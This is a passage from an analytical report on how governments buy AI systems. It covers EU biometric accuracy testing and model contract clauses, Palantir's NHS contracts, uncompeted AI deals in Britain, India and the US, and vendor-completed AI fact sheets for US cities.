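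The decision requires eu-LISA to measure accuracy at least monthly on data that member states capture at real border crossings, but does not require it to publish the results. Before the launch, the agency planned to test the software on real records from the EU's visa database, because testing on artificial faces and fingerprints might hide discrimination. The privacy notice for that test, eu-LISA's *Protection of Your Personal Data*, lists the same four error rates as the decision and mentions the agency's "acceptance thresholds", but gives neither the thresholds nor any results.

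The official statistics do not show how often the software was wrong. For the first eleven weeks, eu-LISA (2026) counted 8,180 refusals of entry and 492,345 exemptions from giving fingerprints. The exemptions matter for accuracy because identification outside law enforcement depends on fingerprints. Officials' public assurances do not give an error rate either. In March 2026 the agency's director called the system "fully stabilised", and the EU's migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, later attributed many of the queues to staff shortages and inadequate airports. Both statements could be true even if the software were rejecting 3% of honest travellers.

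Because the limit is published, a member of the European Parliament can still ask whether the face check wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of travellers in each country and each month since October 2025.

eu-LISA, the agency that bought the system, currently also runs it and measures its performance, so it has an interest in good results. It did plan to give the Commission's research centre and outside experts access to the visa-record test. But in its March 2026 policy brief, *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, eu-LISA acknowledged that the EU has no independent testing body comparable to NIST and that European authorities rely mainly on NIST's results. It also argued that vendors' own tests use undisclosed data and cannot be compared with one another. The EDPS had already advised that vendors' accuracy figures would not give enough reassurance against bias.

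The brief proposes a shared collection of biometric data and a central platform for testing algorithms. The data could come from databases that eu-LISA already runs, so the agency is partly arguing to expand its own work. The argument is still sound, because NIST tests to American requirements and could restrict access to its results. The main obstacle is that EU law clearly allows testing on real travellers' data for the EES, but not for the visa database or the police database that will use the same matching system.

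### The model contract clauses

The model clauses are for the many public bodies, most of them, that buy AI without a legal act that states the error rates. They grew out of the city of Amsterdam's standard terms for buying algorithmic systems. A European version appeared in 2023, after two roundtables between the Commission's industry department, a network of large public buyers and working groups from *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses*, a project of the Living-in.EU network of digital cities. These are all public-sector bodies, and it is unclear whether vendors took part. In March 2025 the Commission's community of public buyers released an update with a full version for high-risk AI, a lighter version for other systems and a commentary.

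The full version is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). It follows the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as deciding on welfare benefits.

| Subject | What the vendor must do | What the buyer must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Hand over design choices, signed and dated test reports, and accuracy for particular groups of people | Who has the skill to read them |
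| Data | Use representative data, record its origin and check it for bias | Which people and places it should represent |
| Testing | Test before delivery against measures and thresholds defined in advance, and on the buyer's own premises if asked | The measures and thresholds |
| Accuracy | Reach the levels in an annex | The annex, which is blank |
| Human oversight | Let staff understand, override and stop the system | How to tell whether they really can |
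| Audit | Open its records, staff and premises to an audit once a year and after any substantial modification | Whether to hold one |

The documentation terms would have helped Wisconsin, whose courts never established how the COMPAS software took gender into account. The clauses require a vendor to explain what its system optimises for and how much the different parameters matter. An optional article also gives the buyer the source code and data sets when the buyer needs them to explain a decision. The buyer may pass this information on to the person affected.

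Other parts of the clauses leave much to the vendor. "Delivery" occurs when the vendor informs the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions. The vendor carries out the conformity assessment by checking its own documents against the requirements, and it judges whether the risks that remain after its safety measures are acceptable. For the invented welfare department, the company selling the fraud software would decide how much risk to honest claimants is tolerable, unless the department writes its own limit.

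The audit is the main check on these requirements. The buyer may use an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. A vendor that fails to fix the defects within the period set in the audit report is in default. The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the vendor a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit finds a breach. A small town may never use this right, but outside audits can uncover serious problems. When the EDPS audited the EU's police database, which Sopra Steria maintains, it found thousands of serious security weaknesses. Biometric Update reports that the company took between eight months and five and a half years to deal with problems after eu-LISA raised them.

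The accuracy annex contains a single instruction, "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." The welfare department could require the system to flag no more than 1% of claims that a full investigation found honest and at least 60% of claims that it found fraudulent. The department would test the system against both limits on 5,000 of its own closed cases, which the vendor has never seen, and report the results separately for each main language group. A buyer that instead copies the vendor's brochure into the annex completes the contract without setting its own accuracy standard.

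### Voluntary use

No public body has to use the clauses, whereas contracting officers must insert GSA's clause. The Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position, and it leaves full responsibility with whoever adopts them. Buyers may adapt them and can apply them to simpler algorithms outside the AI Act. They don't replace a data protection agreement, because they cover duties under the AI Act but not those under the EU's privacy law (datenrecht.ch, 2025).

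Nobody seems to have published a count of the contracts that contain the model clauses. The lawyer Wall's impression, in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, is that they are rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private companies. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells (2025) found the changes in the update really minor, mostly tighter references to the AI Act, and thought the commentary did little to explain how buyers should fit the clauses into the rest of a contract. The blank accuracy annex supports his complaint, because an official who doesn't know which error rates to ask for will find no worked example there.

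### What the AI Act's postponement leaves to contracts

Under the AI Act, the vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data and document the system. A public buyer that uses the system must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. The buyer therefore needs information that only the vendor has, and the model contract clauses oblige the vendor to supply it. An optional clause also requires the vendor to cooperate in the rights assessment.

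These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A town that buys benefit software in January 2027 will therefore get no help from the Act's high-risk rules for at least ten months. It may wait longer, because the Act is more lenient towards systems already on the market. If the town uses the clauses, the vendor must provide the documents, tests and logs starting at delivery, at no extra charge unless they agree otherwise. Without the clauses, the town may have to pay for these later as a change to the contract, when the vendor knows that switching would be expensive.

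Vendors can reasonably argue that the EU granted the extra time because the technical standards were late, and that a buyer who demands compliance early will pay more or attract fewer bids. This is a good reason to drop terms that depend on unfinished standards, but a weak one for dropping signed test reports or an accuracy limit, which a careful vendor should be able to provide today.

A contract is still a weaker protection than a law in one respect. If the vendor breaks a clause, the town can enforce it, but a claimant whom the software wrongly flagged normally cannot, because the claimant is not a party to the contract. Nor will a regulator act on a breach of the clause alone.

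### Turning "human oversight" into a test

Oversight is the hardest of these duties to check. The model clauses require that staff be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Staff must also be able to override the system and halt it with a stop button or something similar. A vendor can easily show an inspector the button, but this gives little evidence of whether a tired caseworker will use it.

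The taxonomy by Abbasi and colleagues, published in June 2026, divides the subject into five areas: explanation, oversight, the user's competence and mental load, traceability, and changes in the system's behaviour. For oversight, they want a buyer to specify where a person must confirm a decision, how staff can override or suspend the system, where doubtful cases go, and who holds which powers. The welfare department might require a caseworker to confirm any decision to stop a payment, allow a supervisor to switch off recommendations for the whole office, and send disputed cases to a named senior officer.

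Buyers can handle each point in one of three ways. The override function is a mandatory requirement, so a product without it fails. The clarity of the explanations can be an evaluation criterion, so that clearer explanations earn a bid more marks. Oversight that works in practice should be an acceptance condition, which Abbasi and colleagues would check by having typical users work through realistic scenarios before the system goes live.

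Their paper gives no numbers, but a buyer could supply them. Suppose twenty caseworkers each decide 50 old claims using the software's recommendations, and testers have planted a wrong recommendation in ten of the 50, making 200 planted errors in total. Another twenty caseworkers decide the same claims without the software. If the unaided group decides 170 of those 200 cases correctly and the group with the software only 110, the software has led staff to make 60 extra mistakes, even though every screen had an override button. The contract could require the group with the software to get at least 90% as many right as the unaided group, which here means 153.

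At ten minutes a claim, the test would take about 333 hours, or just over eight weeks of full-time work for one person. That is reasonable for a system that will handle claims for years, though a small town might have to share the work with neighbouring towns.

A vendor could fairly object that the test result depends on the buyer's own staff. Caseworkers with three minutes per claim and no training would accept almost any output. So the tender has to state the time per claim and the training in advance, and the buyer has to keep to both once the system is running. If the buyer doubles the caseload a year later, the test result no longer reflects the conditions its caseworkers work under.

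Logs cannot replace the planted errors, because an override rate of one in a thousand could mean either that the software is excellent or that caseworkers have stopped reading its recommendations.

The buyer should also repeat the test when the software changes. Abbasi and colleagues recommend an approval process for model updates. The model clauses require a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", which excludes any change the vendor planned for in its first assessment. A vendor that lists regular model updates in that assessment could replace the model every few months without triggering a new one. The department can close this gap by adding one sentence to the contract that requires it to rerun the caseworker test before any new version goes live.

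## AI bought without a new tender in Britain, India and the United States

The European model clauses only help a buyer who is drawing up a new contract, and much government AI arrives without one. A buyer can make a direct award, for example in an emergency. It can make a purchase below the threshold, the value above which the law requires competition. It can order from a vendor panel, a list of companies that won their places in an earlier competition. It can also accept a free or nearly free trial. Sometimes a supplier adds an AI feature to software the buyer already has under contract, without a new purchase.

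When governments buy AI without a new tender, often no public document records what the system should do or how often it may be wrong, and except on some panels, nobody compares the product with a rival's. One buying route can also lead to another. In the English health service, a £1 arrangement came before a contract worth up to £330 million.

### Palantir and the NHS

Palantir, the American data company whose gift of predictive policing software bypassed the city council in New Orleans, began working for the National Health Service (NHS) in England in March 2020. Hospitals were filling with Covid patients, and officials needed to see in one place how many beds, ventilators and staff each hospital had. Palantir supplied Foundry, software that joins separate databases, and charged £1 for the first three months. There was no tender, which is easy to defend because an ordinary competition would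 have outlasted the first wave of the pandemic. The government published the contract that June, after the news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove threatened to sue.

By December 2020 the emergency was a weaker excuse for skipping an open competition, but NHS England, which runs the health service, gave Palantir two more years without one. openDemocracy sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond the pandemic.

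| Date | What NHS England bought from Palantir | Value | Open competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Software for the Covid-19 data store, first three months | £1 | No |
| December 2020 | Two more years of the same | £23.5 million | No |
| June 2023 | Moving existing uses to a new platform | About £25 million | No |
| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform, for up to seven years | Up to £330 million | Yes |

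The Federated Data Platform connects data that hospitals and regional health bodies hold separately, so staff can manage waiting lists, operating theatres and discharges. NHS England published a tender for it in January 2023 and announced in November that a group led by Palantir had won. The largest contract therefore went through a competitive tender, but NHS England blacked out most of its pages when it published the text.

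The June 2023 contract attracted suspicion because NHS England signed it five months before naming the winner. NHS England said hospitals' existing tools had to keep running until the new platform was ready. This is reasonable, since a hospital can't switch off the software that schedules its operations. But hospitals depended on Palantir's software because of two earlier contracts that no other company had been able to bid for.

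By the time of the competition, Palantir's staff had spent nearly three years learning the NHS's data, and NHS staff had spent as long learning Palantir's software. Palantir had gained that experience with the data without competing for it. A fair evaluation would still reward it, so the advantage doesn't show that the officials who scored the bids were biased.

NHS England has told critics that Palantir won an open competition, that the NHS controls the data and that the company may process it only on the NHS's instructions. Palantir makes the same points about data. When the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, opposed the contract in 2025, Palantir's UK head, Louis Mosley, accused it of putting ideology before patients. These replies address privacy and politics but not the complaint about how Palantir became the incumbent.

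The two sides also disagree about whether the platform works. NHS England credits it with extra operations and quicker discharges, but *WIN* (2026), by the campaign group Good Law Project, calls such claims "debunked". A hospital may do more operations after installing new software for other reasons, such as extra staff or money. Comparing the platform with a rival product in similar hospitals over the same months would have provided better evidence than either side has offered.

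### The decision to stay until 2029

The platform contract's break clause allowed the government to leave when the first term ends in early 2027. *UK reviewing Palantir's NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that ministers were conducting a full review in June 2026 under growing pressure to use the clause. Members of Parliament had called the reliance on Palantir a weakness, according to *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* (Constantin, 2026). *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026) reported that by early November ministers planned to extend the deal, over the objections of MPs and medics who disputed the platform's value. The journalists Colbert and Chowdhury (2026) argued in *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir* that an extension would be a mistake.

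On 16 November the health minister James Frith announced that Palantir's NHS contract would end in March 2029. He said the transition would let the NHS end its "over-dependence" on one supplier and find British firms to take over. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that a new tender will start in late 2027. The blogger The Bear (2026) pointed out in *Deep Dive* that the contract could have run until 2031. Writing for Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) objected in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have told Palantir to leave but had instead continued the contract for two more years.

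Foxglove is right about the legal position, but leaving in early 2027 would have been very hard. The 2023 competition took ten months from tender to award, not counting the time needed to move hospitals to the new platform. With a review still under way in June 2026, less time than that remained. To make practical use of a break clause, the NHS would have had to start looking for alternatives in 2025.

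If officials write the next specification by listing the present platform's features, Palantir will fit it best, even if they want a different supplier. They could instead specify the results hospitals need and the formats in which any supplier must hand over the data. They could also give every bidder the documentation that Palantir already has.

### How common uncompeted AI deals are in Britain

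Palantir is an unusually prominent supplier, so its case may not be typical. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) gives a partial count of how often British public bodies skip competition when they buy AI. They had signed more than 280 AI contracts without any competitive process since Labour came to power in July 2024, and another 42 with only limited competition. The total value was more than £500 million.

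The figures come from Sell to State, which sells information about public contracts. It searched contract descriptions for words such as "AI" and "LLM" and for product names such as ChatGPT. The law did not require a tender for about 60% of the contracts. More than a third were awarded directly or without a published call for competition. One of these was a £12 million contract between the Ministry of Defence and the start-up Adarga for a military AI platform.

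Good Law Project objects that the legal thresholds are very high, from £207,720 for bodies such as councils to £5,193,000 for defence and security works. But "works" in procurement normally means construction, so the higher figure has little to do with software. Even if 168 contracts, 60% of the 280, were each worth just under the lower threshold, they would total about £35 million, or 7% of the £500 million. Unless some of them were exempt for reasons other than size, nearly all the money was in the minority of contracts for which the law normally expects a competition or a specific reason not to hold one. A critic of the government should probably concentrate on those.

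Good Law Project calls the count conservative because it leaves out long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers, the British version of a vendor panel. The count also leaves out contracts whose descriptions contain none of the search words, such as Palantir's £20 million contract with the National Energy System Operator and its £240 million contract with the Ministry of Defence, both awarded without competition. Adding those two would raise the total by about half. A search of contracts would also tend to miss free trials and AI features that suppliers add to older software.

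Keyword searches can also pick up spending that isn't mainly on AI. The largest contract in the data, signed in October 2026, is mostly for teaching, and pays KPMG and Ernst and Young to train civil servants in leadership and management as well as AI. The figures also leave out the number of AI contracts that public bodies did put out to competition, so they can't be used to calculate what share skipped it.

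Good Law Project campaigns against Palantir's NHS contract and so has a reason to want a striking figure, but it disclosed its method and what it excluded. The Cabinet Office, which oversees procurement policy, did not explain why so many deals had been awarded without competition.

### India's panel of AI vendors

In November 2025 India's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), the same office that is buying the tender-drafting tool, invited companies to join a panel of AI suppliers. Nearly 80 applied and six won places: Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), NEC Corporation India, Innefu Labs, CoRover, Kyndryl Solutions and Cactus Technology Solutions. Ministries can hire them directly instead of issuing a tender for each AI project, according to ANI's *MeitY Empowers 6 Firms for Government AI Mission* (2026), a news agency report based on a government press release. NeGD lists the panel as valid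 from 23 April 2026 to 23 April 2028 and can extend it by a year.

The competition for places was public, and the division relaxed its terms after receiving vendors' queries. In December 2025 NeGD halved the required average turnover to 25 crore rupees (250 million) and the required staff from 200 to 100. It dropped a rule on net worth and exempted small firms and start-ups from the turnover and staffing rules, having previously promised only to consider an exemption. It also cut the minimum size of a bidder's main past project from 3 crore rupees to 1 crore. But a bidder without at least one project worth 1 crore would get none of the 30 marks for experience, so a start-up that passed the first stage through an exemption could still lose marks because its projects were small.

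Firms on the panel mainly sell people's time. Bidders quoted monthly rates for twelve roles, such as data scientist and AI engineer, and the lowest total set the price for all of them. Innefu Labs, which proposed the masked-face criterion in the national face recognition tender, quoted the lowest total at 40.67 lakh rupees (about 4.1 million rupees), according to Indian Television's *MeitY empanels six firms to power government AI projects*. CoRover had quoted 69 lakh, so it had to cut its total by about 41% to join the panel.

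Fixed rates save ministries from haggling and prevent a favoured vendor from overcharging. They also stop a ministry from paying more for better work when it chooses among panel firms.

The ministry or other public body buying the work writes the requirement for each job. Under the panel's terms, set out in NeGD's *Empanelment of Partner Agencies for Deployment of AI/ML Resources* (2025), the buyer sends a request to all panel firms at the same time. The request lists the roles, the number of people, the length of the job, the location, any special expertise and the expected deliverables. Each firm then has thirty working days to nominate candidates, and the buyer chooses on a "best-fit and first-available basis".

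These rules require the buyer to notify the panel firms but do not mention publishing the request. Ministries may also hire from the panel "without reporting to NeGD", so even NeGD, which runs the panel, may not know what they have bought. A ministry could hire four engineers through the panel to build a face recognition system and leave no public record comparable to the police tender's.

The payment terms suggest that technical requirements may be set after the vendor is hired. Sixty per cent of the payment depends on staff attendance and forty per cent on deliverables, which the buyer and the vendor agree in quarterly planning. For example, panel staff may build image matching for identity checks, and the buyer and the vendor could decide in a planning meeting how many genuine applicants the software may reject. The buyer's experts would at least be present while the system is being built,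 which is an advantage over a specification that nobody revisits. But applicants and rival vendors would have no document to object to.

Ministries can use the panel more openly, as the division did for the tender-drafting tool. With one added sentence, the panel's rules could require a written specification and published answers to vendors' questions for any system that affects people's rights or benefits.

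The division reopened the panel in August 2026, with bids due on 7 September, according to samsearch, a company that sells software to government contractors. Applicants needed at least 75 of 100 technical marks and had to accept the existing rates. The reopening weakens the complaint that six firms have captured the market, although a good company with higher costs than Innefu's has little reason to apply. samsearch also reports that Cactus won a contract in July for an AI platform for government departments, which may be the tender-drafting tool.

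### Vendor-driven purchases by US federal agencies

In the United States, federal auditors have examined purchases that began with the vendor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied thirteen AI purchases by the defence, homeland security and veterans' departments and the GSA, the agency that wrote the standard AI clause. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the cases for variety, so the results can't show how common each kind of purchase is.

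GAO distinguishes agency-directed purchases, in which officials define a need and look for a product, from vendor-driven ones, in which a company introduces a capability no one had asked for. In one vendor-driven case, the GSA bought software to track the maintenance of its buildings and equipment, and the vendor added a customer service chatbot. GSA officials told GAO that the chatbot did not address any defined requirement.

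This may be harmless for a maintenance helpdesk, and the GSA got a new feature without waiting. But without a requirement, the agency has no agreed standard for how often the chatbot may be wrong. GAO warns that agencies that take on AI in this way, without terms written for it, run a higher risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability. The GSA's October 2026 clause would supply some of these terms, but the GSA wrote it for new contracts, so it may not cover a feature that a vendor adds to an old one.

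Using an existing contract can cause a similar problem even when the agency knows what it wants. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. Its officials told GAO that a new contract would have made them miss key deadlines, so they ordered through an existing one. The existing contract did not let them require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. FEMA has since retired the tool, though GAO does not say whether the lack of testing was a reason.

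Agencies also have strong reasons to buy quickly. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that contracts under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award, and that agencies buying at that pace are no longer buying innovation. A chatbot specification written in 2024 might well describe a product that is no longer sold by the time of delivery in 2026.

Maven is a military programme that analyses satellite and aerial images to identify possible targets. Defence officials first funded it without well-defined requirements so that they could get the technology quickly. They later found that they couldn't hold vendors to account for weekly deliverables that no contract defined, and they began adding performance requirements to later contracts. They also gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. This let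 them compare vendors without a long tender, but people outside the military still had no say in what a target-finding system should be required to do.

Vendors have offered low introductory prices to US federal agencies too. In August 2025 the GSA announced government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that initially let each agency use their AI for a dollar or less. At that price agencies could easily try and compare several products, but they could not tell what a product would cost once their staff relied on it. GSA officials told GAO that they run performance tests on leading models, partly to judge whether new versions justify prices that are often much higher.

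GAO's four modest recommendations, one for each agency, would require officials to record and share what they learn from AI purchases. All four agencies agreed. This might have helped the veterans' department, which in 2023 gave up software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. Nobody recorded the lessons, though the department had several other AI projects on preventing suicide.

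### Purchases that US cities did not review

Small purchases are hardest to follow in city government. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on nineteen interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each, which also provided the New Orleans example. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and checked their accounts against the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies. They found their first contacts through their own professional networks and asked those people to introduce others. The sample leans towards large cities and probably describes places with more staff and expertise than most American towns.

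All seven cities already used AI from outside vendors, and employees described several ways to get it without a full tender. A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, often without adding its own terms. It can also accept donated software from a company, a foundation or a university. Below a certain price, an employee can buy a subscription with a government purchasing card and accept the vendor's standard terms.

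A procurement director in one city explained that the price limits are meant to sort purchases by risk, on the assumption that the most expensive projects are the most dangerous. That works fairly well for office furniture but fails for free software that handles sensitive information. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. In another, an employee used a free AI tool to transcribe conversations, and an IT leader worried that the vendor could collect residents' information and use it to improve its models. He said his department had trouble finding out about purchases below the limit before they were made.

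The cities did not all work this way. One required a central review of anything involving an outside company, including donations. Three had a separate AI review, run by IT staff, that could cover free and cheap tools as well as large contracts. One of these three built the review into the online purchasing system its employees already used, so staff could be fairly confident of catching new AI. These reviews covered cases that changes to tender templates, such as the fact sheets some cities now ask vendors to fill in, could not.

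Johnson and colleagues also found problems in purchases that did go through the full process. When a vendor kept its system behind a paywall, cities had to sign a contract before they could use it, and once harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One team bought a chatbot without ever discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give wrong information. Officials can ask about such risks during a tender, but they have to know which questions to ask.

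### Speed, price and the missing requirement

Suppose a vendor offers the invented welfare department its fraud software free for six months. Under many cities' rules nobody has to review the purchase, because it is below every spending threshold. Those thresholds are based on the risk to the budget, not the risk to households. If the software is Product A, it will wrongly flag 480 honest households, the same number as if the department had paid a million for it.

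A city could instead base review on whether the software helps decide something about a person. The free fraud software would get a review, while a tool that tidies up the minutes of a parks meeting would pass without a form. This would also address the fair objection that reviewing every $5 subscription would overwhelm staff and push employees to use AI without telling anyone.

In an emergency, a buyer may have no time to write a full specification, but it can still publish a page afterwards on what the software is for, what data it uses and when the arrangement ends. If NHS England had done this in spring 2020 and opened a competition that autumn, other companies could have bid before Palantir had a lead of nearly three years. The NHS might still have chosen Palantir, but it would have had other products to compare it with.

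A competition would have required officials managing a pandemic to spend weeks on bids, and changing supplier in the middle of the second wave could have disrupted reporting from hospitals. A shorter contract than the two-year one signed in December would have reduced that risk while still setting a date for competition.

The best time to set requirements for a free trial is before it starts, when the department can still refuse without inconveniencing anyone. The welfare department could write down the same error limits it would put in a contract, and pay for the software afterwards only if the software meets them. The department could also invite a second vendor to run its product on the same claims.

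## Fact sheets that vendors fill in for US cities

Before a public body can set error limits for a trial or a contract, it needs some idea of how well the product works, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the seller. Many US cities and counties now do this with a standard form, the AI FactSheet, on which a vendor answers 23 open questions about its system. The answers are vendor self-disclosure, which means that nobody outside the company checks them. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) write that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the form. In the 39 completed sheets they read, vendors usually explained what a product was for but gave little evidence of how well it worked.

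### Who made the form, and why

In 2023 staff at the City of San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. Officials elsewhere had the same trouble, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, so San José proposed working together. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting that November. In March 2024 the coalition published the FactSheet, along with a model AI policy and a set of contract terms. By August 2025 more than 850 public agencies had joined (GovAI Coalition 2025), though members don't have to use the FactSheet.

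The idea depends on bargaining power, because a company can ignore one city's questionnaire but has more reason to answer one that hundreds of customers send. Polsky and Doty (2024) add in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* that vendors would save time by filling in a single document for many buyers. Doty works on AI for San José, so this argument is partly the coalition's own case for its form.

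On the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, vendors describe the system's purpose, its training and test data, its biases and the conditions in which it works badly. In the performance box, they list the measures used, the system's current scores and how a user can monitor performance after installation. In another box, they state whether they or an independent party have studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency may see the study.

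The coalition calls the answers "nutrition facts". Unlike food manufacturers, who have to report calories in the same unit, each vendor chooses its own measure, test data and wording.

In the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), the procurement officer requires the sheet during a purchase, and the agency's chief AI officer uses it to decide whether the system meets the agency's needs. Vendors can also send sheets to a registry, where agencies search for and compare products. The coalition hoped to have 200 sheets there by March 2025. In October 2025 Kuehnert and colleagues had 39 to study, including some that were not public. Other vendors may have sent theirs directly to buyers.

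### The translation tool with a secret accuracy score

Polsky and Doty describe an agency that was buying translation software through a competitive bid. One vendor refused to share its accuracy measure, saying it was proprietary, so the agency could not compare that vendor's system with the others.

An accuracy score is hard to justify as a trade secret, because knowing that a system gets nine sentences in ten right doesn't show a rival how to build it. But the vendor had some reason to be cautious, since translation scores depend heavily on the test sentences and a competitor that tested on easier ones would look better. A buyer could remove that concern by giving every bidder the same sentences. It could also exclude vendors that refuse to answer. One IT director in the earlier interviews by Johnson and colleagues did this because her city's policy did not accept "proprietary" as an answer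 about performance.

The City of San José's *AI system review* gives an example of a useful answer. It covers a Google translation tool for the city's non-emergency helpline and uses an earlier version of the fact sheet. It reports BLEU scores, which measure how closely a machine's translation matches one made by a person. Translation from Vietnamese into English scored 34, while translation from English into Vietnamese and between English and Spanish in both directions scored 58 to 74. On the rough scale printed beside the scores, 34 counts as understandable to good.

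The tool translates residents' Vietnamese requests into English for the city, and a poor translation could send a crew to the wrong problem. San José therefore used the low score for Vietnamese into English to decide where to put its effort. The city approved the tool because mistakes had limited consequences and staff could correct them, and it recommended adding better Vietnamese examples.

A footnote on the sheet acknowledges that Google discourages comparing BLEU scores between languages, so the ranking is less certain than it looks from the scores. City staff also seem to have written many of the answers themselves. The entry on the conditions that suit the system notes that no specific documentation was provided, then continues with "We can infer". The sheet is therefore unusually informative in good part because of the city's work, which included training the system on the city's own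 vocabulary.

### What 39 vendors disclosed

Kuehnert and colleagues, three of them at Carnegie Mellon University, scored the 39 sheets with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Two researchers separately scored each sheet on four subjects, from one point for little or no relevant information to three for specific information, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten officials for 60 to 90 minutes each.

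Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 got full marks. Many described clearly what their product was for, such as helping with building permits or spotting run-down property. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark, ten got the middle mark and seven got full marks.

No vendor got full marks on performance. Twenty-one reported no results, and 18 of them mentioned a measure without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results used a public dataset, so buyers could not repeat the tests or compare two products on the same questions. When asked how they governed their AI, many vendors left boxes blank, supplied broken links or wrote that the work was still in progress.

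The marks measure how much a vendor disclosed, not the quality of its product. Excellent software would score one if its vendor disclosed little about it. A vendor that invented a detailed test would score three, because the rubric doesn't involve testing the software and neither does the coalition's review, which mostly checks that sheets are complete.

Some vendors gave useful answers about training data. The vendor of an AI writing aid, for example, explained that it trains on a random sample of text from free individual accounts, after removing identifying details. A city that reads this has reason to buy business accounts and to tell staff not to paste residents' letters into the free version.

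### What a buyer could not learn

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city that used this product in a chatbot answering 2,000 residents' questions a month could expect about 200 bad answers a month, if residents asked the same sort of questions as the vendor's testers did. But the vendor did not describe its test questions. They might have been about library opening hours, while residents ask whether they qualify for a rent subsidy.

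The city also couldn't tell what the bad answers were like. The harm is small if the chatbot tells those 200 residents it doesn't know and gives them a phone number, but some will lose money if it confidently gives them the wrong deadline for an appeal. The vendor also didn't give the size of the test. A system that got 45 of 50 questions right would score 90%, but a test that small is consistent with a true rate from about 79% to 96%.

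Another vendor, selling a chatbot for office staff, disclosed more. It counted an answer as good only if it was correct and addressed the question, and it reported a score of 79.5% against a target of 90%. Kuehnert and colleagues gave the vendor's response two points out of three because it included a result but no method.

A buyer comparing the two sheets would probably prefer the 90%. But the second vendor may have used harder questions or a stricter definition, and it was the one that admitted missing its target. The less candid company can therefore look better on sheets like these. Some vendors wrote only "high accuracy", which gives buyers no figure to compare.

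Other vendors answered the performance question with marketing figures. One promised a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", but this figure doesn't show whether the reports were accurate or whether the reduction accounts for the time staff spend correcting them.

### Vendors outside the sample

The vendors in the study had chosen to fill in a fact sheet or to take part in a coalition that promotes disclosure, and the researchers recruited interviewees who were visibly active in that coalition. The 39 include no companies that refuse to fill in fact sheets, like those Johnson and colleagues heard about, so vendors in general may disclose even less than this group did.

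The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a large company might publish nothing and still give serious buyers detailed technical documentation under a confidentiality agreement. The nine vendor interviewees all came from firms with no more than 200 employees, so the study provides little evidence about how the biggest suppliers behave.

The researchers also did not collect answers from similar vendors that had never seen the form, so they can't show whether it increased disclosure. San José started with vendors that were reluctant to share anything, so a sheet with a clear statement of purpose may well be an improvement. The researchers did not follow any purchase to see whether a sheet changed the decision.

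The researchers who assessed the project volunteered in the coalition, attended its meetings with vendors, and partnered with its leaders. These ties gave them access to sheets and people that an outsider would have had trouble reaching. The ties might also have softened their conclusions, but the scores are unflattering.

### Why vendors wrote so little

The interviews suggest several reasons. First, the sheet is an advertisement as well as a disclosure. The coalition lists completed sheets in a searchable registry, so a sheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. Few companies would list their failures on a sheet like this, and an agency that wants evidence for a risk assessment gets a document written to attract customers.

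Vendors also feared that anything they wrote to a government could become public through a records request and reach a competitor. Small firms without lawyers worried most. They saw their prompts and methods of adapting a model as their main advantage, and thought a rival might work out the design from a detailed fact sheet.

This is a good reason to withhold a method but a weaker one to withhold a test result. A vendor can report that its chatbot got 430 of 500 permit questions right without revealing a single prompt. Disclosure would still put it at a disadvantage, since a competitor could quote the 70 failures. A law requiring all bidders to report the same measure would largely remove that disadvantage, which no vendor can do by disclosing alone.

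The coalition's contract terms may add to vendors' caution. They require a vendor to keep its FactSheet accurate, so what it writes there can become a legal duty. A buyer can hold a vendor to a figure such as 79.5%, but could hardly prove a breach of "high accuracy". Kuehnert and colleagues name legal risk as one of the pressures on vendors, though they don't link it to this term.

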